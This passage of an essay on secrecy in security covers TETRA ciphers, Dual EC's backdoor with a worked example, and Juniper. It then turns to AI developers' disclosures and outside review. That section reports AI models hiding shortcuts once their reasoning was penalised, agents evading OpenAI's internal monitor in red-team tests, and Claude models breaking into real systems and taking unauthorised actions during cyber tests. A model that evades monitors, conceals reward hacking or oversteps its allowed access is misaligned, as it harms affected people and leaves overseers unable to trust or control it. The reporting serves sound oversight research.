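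Export controls weakened TEA1, as they had weakened the encryption in web browsers. Because the cipher was secret, buyers did not know this and thought they were getting 80-bit security. The manufacturers knew, and ETSI said they could have advised their customers, but restricted sharing failed here because the manufacturers were also selling the radios.

The other serious flaw affected every TETRA cipher. Radios generate keystream from the key and the network's time, which base stations broadcast without authentication. An attacker with a false base station could turn back a radio's clock and make it reuse keystream. Murgatroyd said that all the flaws except TEA1's were in the public part of the standard. This is true of the clock flaw, so outsiders could have found it at any time in more than twenty years. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged researchers from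 studying TETRA. Murgatroyd's claim is less accurate for a flaw that let a false base station set a radio's session key to zero, because Meijer's team could identify it only after seeing the secret authentication functions.

Midnight Blue warned governments and manufacturers more than 18 months before it went public in July 2023. By then ETSI had three replacement ciphers, which it also meant to keep secret. In October its committee agreed unanimously to publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new. ETSI (2023) explained that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is in wide use. Critics had made a similar argument for years. ETSI published the new ciphers in July 2024.

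Some of the published TETRA ciphers are still weak. TEA7, the new cipher for industry, takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of 56 bits, according to *TETRA Algorithm set B* (2024), the summary of a talk by Midnight Blue at the 38C3 conference. DES keys were also 56 bits long, which was already too short in the 1990s. Buyers can now look up these weaknesses in ETSI's *Additional security measures introduced in TETRA standards* (2026), which gives the reduced strengths of TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 and attributes them to export control.

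In 2023 Midnight Blue suggested adding end-to-end encryption as a defence against the flaws it had found. In August 2025 the firm reported on one such encryption product, taken from a Sepura radio. The product used AES with a 128-bit key, but one variant cut the key to 56 bits. An attacker could also insert false voice messages. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* says that sellers had not told customers clearly about the shorter key, and that many governments may not know about it.

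### Ciphers chosen in public

The US standards agency NIST chose AES through an open contest. It received 15 designs in 1998 and invited everyone to attack them. Cryptographers found a weakness in one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000. In 2011 researchers published an attack on the full cipher with 128-bit keys that needed about 2¹²⁶ trials instead of 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

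In 2016 NIST started another contest, for ciphers that could resist quantum computers. Rainbow, a signature scheme, reached the final round. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, showed how to recover a key for Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, under consideration. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at a Belgian university, used a theorem from 1997 to break SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

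These published designs failed, and public scrutiny was slow to find their flaws. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011, and Rainbow from 2005. But the contests revealed the flaws before many people depended on either method. Companies that had tested SIKE on real web traffic had combined it with ordinary encryption, so its failure did not expose their users.

WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, shows that publishing a design achieves little when few experts examine it. It was part of a standard published in 1997. WEP made each packet's key by joining a 24-bit number to a fixed secret, so a busy network ran out of numbers and reused keystream within hours. Cryptographers explained this in 2000 and 2001, and others soon found a way to recover the secret. By 2007 this took less than a minute. WEP remained in use despite the warnings, and from 2005 thieves used a shop's weak Wi-Fi to break into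 the network of the American retailer TJX and steal at least 45 million card numbers.

### Counting the ciphers nobody has seen

Strobel and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of secret schemes for electronic locks and keys turned out to be flawed once outsiders saw them. This covers only the schemes that outsiders exposed. NIST's contests had a known number of entrants, so we can say how many failed, but nobody has a list of all the secret ciphers in use, so we can't calculate their failure rate. Researchers also tend to choose targets they already suspect are flawed.

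Some secret ciphers, including Skipjack, have done reasonably well after exposure. RC4, the cipher inside WEP, was a trade secret until someone leaked it in 1994. Websites kept using it until about 2015, though its flaws became steadily clearer. TEA3, the TETRA cipher for police outside Europe, contains an odd component that led one cryptographer to predict a published attack within a year. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* found more strange structure but no practical attack.

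The selection also leaves out some failures. Researchers at Bochum obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found its weakness independently, but did not intend to publish. Intelligence agencies that break a cipher have strong reasons to keep that secret. So we cannot use the table to estimate what proportion of secret ciphers are weak. It is better evidence that some very weak ones reached hundreds of millions of people and stayed in use for decades, as we would expect if the asymmetry claim is true. The weaknesses in A5/2, GEA-1 and TEA1 were deliberate, so more reviewers with access to the secret designs would not have removed them.

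Nicolas Courtois, a cryptographer who published an attack on MIFARE Classic in 2009, argued that disclosure also does harm. A website can replace a broken cipher in a day, but a transport company has to replace its cards and readers, and in the meantime anyone can download the attack. This is a good reason to warn manufacturers before publishing, as the Nijmegen and Midnight Blue researchers did. It is a weaker reason to keep designs secret from the start, because a flaw is cheapest to fix before any cards are sold.

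AI has made long-term secrecy harder to rely on. Researchers exposed all the ciphers in the table before AI agents could do much of the reverse engineering. By 2026 such agents could rebuild usable source code from finished programs, a job that used to take skilled people months or years. Recovering a cipher from a radio's software is a similar task, and the result is easy to check because the copy must produce the same bits as the radio. Someone still has to get the software out of a protected chip, which was the hard part for Midnight Blue. AI has also begun to produce new results in cryptography, which threaten both published and secret ciphers. Secret ciphers are more exposed because they may lose their secrecy and face their first serious attack in the same week. Crypto-1 stayed secret for 14 years and TEA1 for more than 25, but a manufacturer designing a card or radio now cannot count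 on secrecy lasting nearly that long.

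## The Dual EC random number generator, 2004 to 2016

The NSA designed Dual EC, a random number generator whose algorithm was public. Only the origin of two of its constants was secret, whereas makers of phones, cards and radios hid whole ciphers. Outsiders worked out that the constants could hide a backdoor, but products kept using them for years.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

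Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, which must stay secret, and nonces, which are sent unencrypted at the start of a connection so that no two connections are alike. A computer gathers a little true randomness from physical events, and an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator turns this short secret into a long run of numbers.

The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program asks for output, the generator calculates the output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same algorithm and predict all later output. The same generator often makes both nonces and keys, so an attacker who could work out the state from a nonce could also calculate the keys.

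### Two points on a curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, where each arithmetic result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed prime. A simple rule adds any two points to give a third. Adding together *s* copies of a point *Q* gives *sQ*. A computer can do this quickly even if *s* has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *Q* and *sQ*.

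Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. From a state *s*, it outputs the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* without the first 16 bits, and the next state is the *x*-coordinate of *sP*. The main version works with 256-bit numbers, so each block of output has 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. If they can recover the point *sQ* from the output, they can multiply it by *d*:

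*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so the attacker never needs to know *s*. The attacker must still guess the missing 16 bits, which have 65,536 possible values. About half of these give no point on the curve. The rest give two points each, but both lead to the same state, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. The attacker calculates what each candidate would produce next and compares it with the real output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, replaced *Q* with a point of their own and found that 32 bytes of output always identified the state.

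The curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, with remainders after division by 17, is small enough to work through by hand. Take *Q* = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are:

| *Q* | 2*Q* | 3*Q* | 4*Q* | 5*Q* | 6*Q* | 7*Q* | 8*Q* | 9*Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The multiples from 10*Q* to 18*Q* repeat the *x*-coordinates of *Q* to 9*Q* in reverse order. 19*Q* counts as zero, and 20*Q* is *Q* again. Let *d* be 3, so that *P* = 3*Q* = (10, 6), and let the secret state be 6.

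1. The generator calculates 6*Q* = (16, 13) and outputs 16.
2. It calculates 6*P* = 18*Q* = (5, 16), so its next state is 5.
3. The attacker sees 16 and puts it into the equation. 16³ + 2 × 16 + 2 is 4,130, which leaves a remainder of 16, so *y* is 4 or 13.
4. The attacker multiplies (16, 13) by 3 and gets (5, 16). The next state must be 5, and the next output will be 9, the *x*-coordinate of 5*Q*.

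If the generator dropped the first of the five binary digits, 16 (10000) would come out as 0, and the attacker would have to consider both 0 and 16. Starting from 0 leads to state 6, which would produce 0 next. Starting from 16 leads to state 5, which would produce 9. When the generator produces 9, the attacker knows that 16 was right.

Whoever creates the points can easily know *d*. In the example, a designer who calculated *Q* as 13*P* would know that 3*Q* is 39*P*, which equals *P* because 39 = 2 × 19 + 1. On a curve this small, anyone could find *d* by trial. The real curve has about 10⁷⁷ points, so an outsider cannot tell whether the designer kept *d*.

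### How it became a standard

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) uses drafts, emails and patent files to trace the algorithm's history. (Bernstein is the Daniel Bernstein who sued over Snuffle.) In 2003 the United States objected to an entire draft standard on random numbers at ISO, the international standards body, although 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The Americans supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, with the same *P* and *Q* that NIST later adopted. ISO published its standard, including Dual EC, in 2005.

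NIST presented Dual EC at a workshop in July 2004. That October John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the American standard, asked Don Johnson, who had given the presentation, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had that private key could use the backdoor. Johnson added that *Q* could have come from a public procedure instead, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

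In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves, applied for a patent that described how to use the backdoor and how to prevent it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the same problem that year with the committee drafting the standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them should be able to get government certification.

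In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen raised a simpler objection with NIST, that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. In May two researchers at Eindhoven improved his attack and called the generator insecure. Dropping many more bits from each block of output would have dealt with the bias and also closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without that change. Certicom's patent application, which explained the backdoor, went online the next month.

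A March 2007 revision of the standard made the backdoor more useful. Programs could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state, and under the 2006 rules this often stopped an attacker who had seen only one block. The new version updated the state once more at the end of each request, which let the attacker compute the state before the next input was mixed in. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done that without helping an attacker.

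In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at Crypto, the main American cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, only pointing out that outsiders did not know how *Q* had been chosen. In November Schneier publicised the problem in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence of anyone having the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. But Johnson had told Kelsey three years earlier that *Q* came from a private key, which suggests that somebody had held that key.

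### The Snowden documents

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing $250 million a year, whose methods included influencing standards and putting weaknesses into commercial products. According to the *New York Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual EC.

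Within days NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. On 19 September, as Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), RSA Security told developers not to use Dual EC, the default generator in its BSAFE software. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made it the default. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that most of the remaining customers for these tools were the federal government and its suppliers, and that Dual EC helped them meet certification rules. His explanation and the Reuters report could both be true. NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft revision of the standard in April 2014.

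No one outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept *d*. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in May 2014 that he had expected nobody else to use such a slow and ugly algorithm, and that others had been free to choose their own points. He also said that he had challenged critics to recover real data using their own points, and that none had.

Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had published such an attack the month before in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They replaced the points in four software libraries with points for which they knew *d*, then attacked TLS connections using a cluster of 16 processors.

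| Library | Dual EC the default? | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 63 minutes using several connections, 3 hours using one |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | 1 second to 83 minutes or more, depending on what the attacker knew of the extra input |

The attack times differ mostly because of small programming choices. A TLS server normally sends 28 random bytes in one piece, so the attacker has to guess four missing bytes instead of two. BSAFE for C saved its unused output for the next request, which revealed a full block. OpenSSL's version had passed government certification even though a bug stopped it from running with Dual EC switched on, so probably nobody had used it. In 2008, a consultant and an NSA employee wrote a proposal for a TLS extension that would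 have made servers send more random bytes. BSAFE included the extension as an option, and it cut the work of an attack by a factor of about 65,000.

Once attackers had the generator's internal state, they could read recorded connections as well as new ones. With some types of signature, they could also work out the server's long-term signing key and impersonate it.

### Why the warning was not enough

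Outsiders could find the possible backdoor because the algorithm was public, and at least two groups had done so independently by 2005. They could not find out whether the NSA had kept *d*, and NIST treated that uncertainty as a reason to leave the standard unchanged. NIST staff later told reviewers that they had asked whether there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

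Certification was a large part of the problem. The standard let users generate their own points but advised against it, and the certification rules required the original ones. A company that heeded the warning and wanted to sell to the government could use one of the standard's three other generators, which were much faster, but it could not make Dual EC safe by generating its own points and still get it certified.

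Many cryptographers considered Dual EC dead by the end of 2007, and few seem to have checked whether products still used it, although NIST's list of certified products showed dozens that included it. Brown later said he had expected the publicity to make NIST withdraw the points. The warnings before Three Mile Island failed in a similar way, when an expert put the right question in a public file and assumed somebody would deal with it.

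NIST also had some reason to trust the NSA, whose unexplained changes to DES and SHA had turned out to strengthen both. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and Kelsey had written in a draft that he had reached the limit of his competence.

### What the outside reviewers recommended

In 2014 NIST asked seven outsiders to examine how it made standards. They included Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, Edward Felten of Princeton, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel and Steven Lipner of Microsoft. Federal law did not let them write a joint report, so NIST (2014) published their separate reports along with a summary by its standing advisory committee.

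The reviewers broadly agreed that NIST should hire more cryptographers, keep proper records of objections and use open contests like the one that produced AES. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to judge and reject that advice. Rivest suggested starting with a team of about 40 cryptographers. Lipner wanted no standard to include constants whose origin NIST could not explain. Felten said NIST could have held a public ceremony to choose new points at random, which would have removed the suspicion with little effort.

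Rivest's boldest proposal was to ask the NSA whether any other standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the agency knew. If the NSA refused to answer, NIST should treat every standard with significant NSA input as tainted unless it had a proof of security. The rule would have been harsh, since NIST might have had to replace good standards, but it would have given the NSA a reason to answer.

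The reviewers relied mostly on NIST's summaries because many of the original emails were still awaiting clearance for release, and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent but that he could not tell whether it had been complicit. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments after the review.

### Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls, which companies used to run virtual private networks. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, the code created one hole that let intruders log in as administrators and another that let eavesdroppers decrypt private network traffic.

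The second hole, which allowed decryption, came from Dual EC. Juniper added the algorithm in 2008 with its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, and in 2012 someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with another. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the journal version of the study, reports that creating this hole required changing only a few constants.

Juniper had assured customers in 2013 that Dual EC was harmless in its devices because a second generator processed the output before anything used it. The researchers reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. The loop that should have run it shared a counter with another part of the program, which had already set the counter to its final value. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual EC output.

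Other changes in the same 2008 release helped an attacker. Nonces grew from 20 bytes to 32, enough to reveal a full block, although the researchers knew of no security benefit to the change. The device also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the keys they would accompany, so an attacker who saw a single connection could often decrypt it. The researchers confirmed this by buying a NetScreen device and installing a *Q* for which they knew *d*.

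ScreenOS had therefore been vulnerable since 2008 to anyone who knew *d* for Juniper's original *Q*. Whether anyone knew *d* is unknown, and Juniper declined to say more about the intrusion.

### Did secrecy serve the NSA?

If the NSA kept *d*, Dual EC was a cleverer way to read foreign communications than export-grade keys, because only the holder of *d* could use the backdoor. The agency needed to hide how it made *Q*, since a public procedure would have left nobody with *d*. It may have read valuable traffic this way, but there is no public record of what it gained.

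The secrecy also made experts suspect a backdoor, because an honest designer had little reason to hide where *Q* came from. They avoided the algorithm, which probably kept it out of many of the products that would have interested the NSA most. If Coviello was right about RSA's customers, the people most exposed to the backdoor included the American government and its suppliers.

Juniper's case showed that someone else could take over a backdoor without learning the original secret. Because Juniper used Dual EC, an intruder who could alter its code only had to swap one meaningless-looking number for another, and Juniper took about three years to notice. Without Dual EC, the intruder might have planted some other weakness. The NSA, which was responsible for protecting American networks, had promoted the algorithm that made this possible, though it did not choose Juniper's *Q*. The device might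 have been just as vulnerable if Juniper's own programmers had made all the mistakes innocently.

The secrecy also damaged safety work unrelated to random numbers. The NSA had supplied the starting values for the elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard without explaining how it chose them. Nobody has found a weakness in those curves, and Preneel wrote that most experts believed they had no backdoor. Felten and Rivest nevertheless advised NIST to offer alternatives, because it could no longer ask people to simply trust the NSA's choices.

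## What AI developers withhold and what outside reviewers have found, 2019 to 2026

Leading AI companies, like the NSA with Dual EC, say very little about how they build their models. Several have let outside reviewers see part of what they withhold, so in a few cases we can compare the public account with what the reviewers saw.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own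 copy.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the hardware, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told the Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

The same report had about 60 pages on safety, including a description of a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. A small outside group called ARC Evals helped run the test. The group became METR that December and has since done many of the outside reviews of AI developers.

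### What developers publish now

| | Usually published | Usually withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on standard tests, for released models | Model size, training data and methods, most results for unreleased models |
| Safety | Safety policies, test results for each new model, some risk reports and accounts of incidents | Many examples of misbehaviour, details of internal monitoring, evidence that would also help rivals |

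Some companies, many of them Chinese, still publish their models' parameters, so anyone can test the models without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. But a finished model reveals little about what its developer saw during training or how the developer's own staff use it.

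Developers have recently begun to release some capability data for the sake of safety. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released the equivalent record for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies adopt common limits on loss, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that loss does not measure the effects of the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

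### The evidence missing from the November assessment

In 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems improve their successors quickly, people may have too little time to check each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

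METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

The public cannot properly check how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This material would help rivals, but it is also the best evidence of how much time people have. Mayak posed a similar problem, because an honest account of its waste in the river would have revealed how much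 plutonium the plant had made.

Anthropic had already published a risk report in August, and METR saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement sounded much more certain than the company was, though it was not false.

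The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review was not necessarily the reason.

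Without the data, some well-informed outsiders had underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team had not expected a large one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same in public. The withheld evidence mostly helped people who had not trusted the companies' statements.

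Legislators have not seen the evidence either. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but said it did not rule out giving the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. His position seems right, because rivals could learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, and the American physicists who investigated nuclear weapons for Congress in 1990 had seen secrets at least as sensitive.

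### Misalignment and monitoring

In October, METR had reviewed another part of the August risk report, which covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

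They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since they could teach an attacker, or a later model trained on public text, what the monitors miss. Even so, the public got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and only readers with private access could correct it.

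Reviewers with access have also caught simpler mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how well the model could do research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

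Some reviews needed few important redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Secrecy seems to do the most damage to reviews of how fast the models are improving, because competitors most want that information.

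Access has also led to changes. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that it now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

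### How independent the reviewers are

METR's reviews meet only part of the definition of independent review. METR did not build the models and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models. But the companies decide what it sees. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could not discuss.

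*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close social ties to them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. During the November assessment, one METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

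The criticism of METR's social ties is fair, but METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's risk report was inadequate. SE Gyges makes the stronger objection that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Sandia's engineers had far better access to the warheads they worried about, and still waited years for repairs.

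The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, cannot require developers to submit them. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to give AISI its latest model for testing.

### Mistakes the developers published

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. In October 2026 *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning during a training run. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so the drop in open discussion made it look better behaved than it was.

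Google's disclosure is useful to every developer that monitors its models in the same way, and Google gave away little by publishing it. IBM and the NSA kept the T attack to themselves, and other companies went on designing ciphers that it could break. Anthropic has disclosed similar errors. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company admitted in its August report that it had exposed written reasoning to grading, and that unmonitored agents had once had access to sensitive resources.

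Anthropic also reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the break-ins:

1. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July.
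2. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The January incident sat for about seven months among more records than anyone could read, though nobody seems to have hidden it. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own security failures as well as the models.

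AISI reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Because an outside tester had published first, Anthropic had much less choice about whether to discuss the case.

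### Incident-reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office can share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymous summary each year.

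New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reports, which go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Under all three laws, the reports go to officials rather than the public.

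Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have counted as critical incidents under California's law. The law covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers to escape control outside a test. It therefore misses many precursors, the events that nuclear engineers learned most from. It also does not require the office to send detailed lessons to other developers, as INPO does for power plants.

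### Comparing safety with capabilities

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before while the company withheld nearly everything about how it made them. But Anthropic justifies its redactions on the assumption that secrecy slows product work at other companies. If that is true, secrecy holds back both product and safety work across the industry, and the asymmetry claim depends on which it holds back more.

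There are many indexes of what models can do, but no agreed index of progress in alignment. One rough substitute is the share of its computing power that a company spends on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, included figures on how the company allocates its computing power. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety as part of its assessment, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even a verified figure would only show how much effort went into safety, and a company could spend a great deal on research that repeats what a rival has found but not published.

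## Whether the lessons carry over to AI alignment

When Anthropic redacts safety evidence, it judges that the evidence would help rivals more than it would help the people checking its models. Computer security researchers have long had a similar argument about whether publishing a program's code helps attackers more than defenders.

### When openness helps the defender

Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued in 2002 that under ideal conditions it helps both equally. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, started from the way testers find bugs. They find the most obvious ones first, and the rest take longer and longer. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that a large program will fail in the next hour is roughly

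*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. If *K* is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will survive about 10,000 hours of attack.

If the company hides the code, and this makes every bug seven times harder to find, the testers find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would have found in 1,429 hours with the code. More bugs remain, but attackers also need seven times as long to find one, which brings their time back to about 10,000 hours (7 × 1,429).

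Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, noted that some people had misread this equivalence as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He was more interested in what breaks the equivalence. Companies often keep quiet about bugs until someone forces them to act. His team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publication, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

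Attackers also have the advantage when a program has many rare bugs. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which would show up once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove only about 1,000 of the million, so the chance that the defender has removed the bug the attacker finds is about one in a thousand.

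The same formula gives a different answer for accidents. A reactor fails when it gets into a bad state, whether or not anyone has read its design. If secrecy slows reviewers sevenfold but doesn't slow accidents, 10,000 hours of review leave a system that fails about every 1,429 hours. Openness should therefore help reactors more than ciphers. A misaligned AI could resemble either case. A model that misunderstands its task fails by accident, but one that tries to evade its monitors is an attacker that may have read about those monitors.

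*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the legal scholar Peter Swire, begins with two slogans that contradict each other. Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, and the wartime military said that loose lips sink ships. Swire thought each was right in its own setting, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The table gives an example of each combination.

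| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Open source: the design of a widely used cipher |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: where an army has laid its mines | Information sharing: what would disable a power station |

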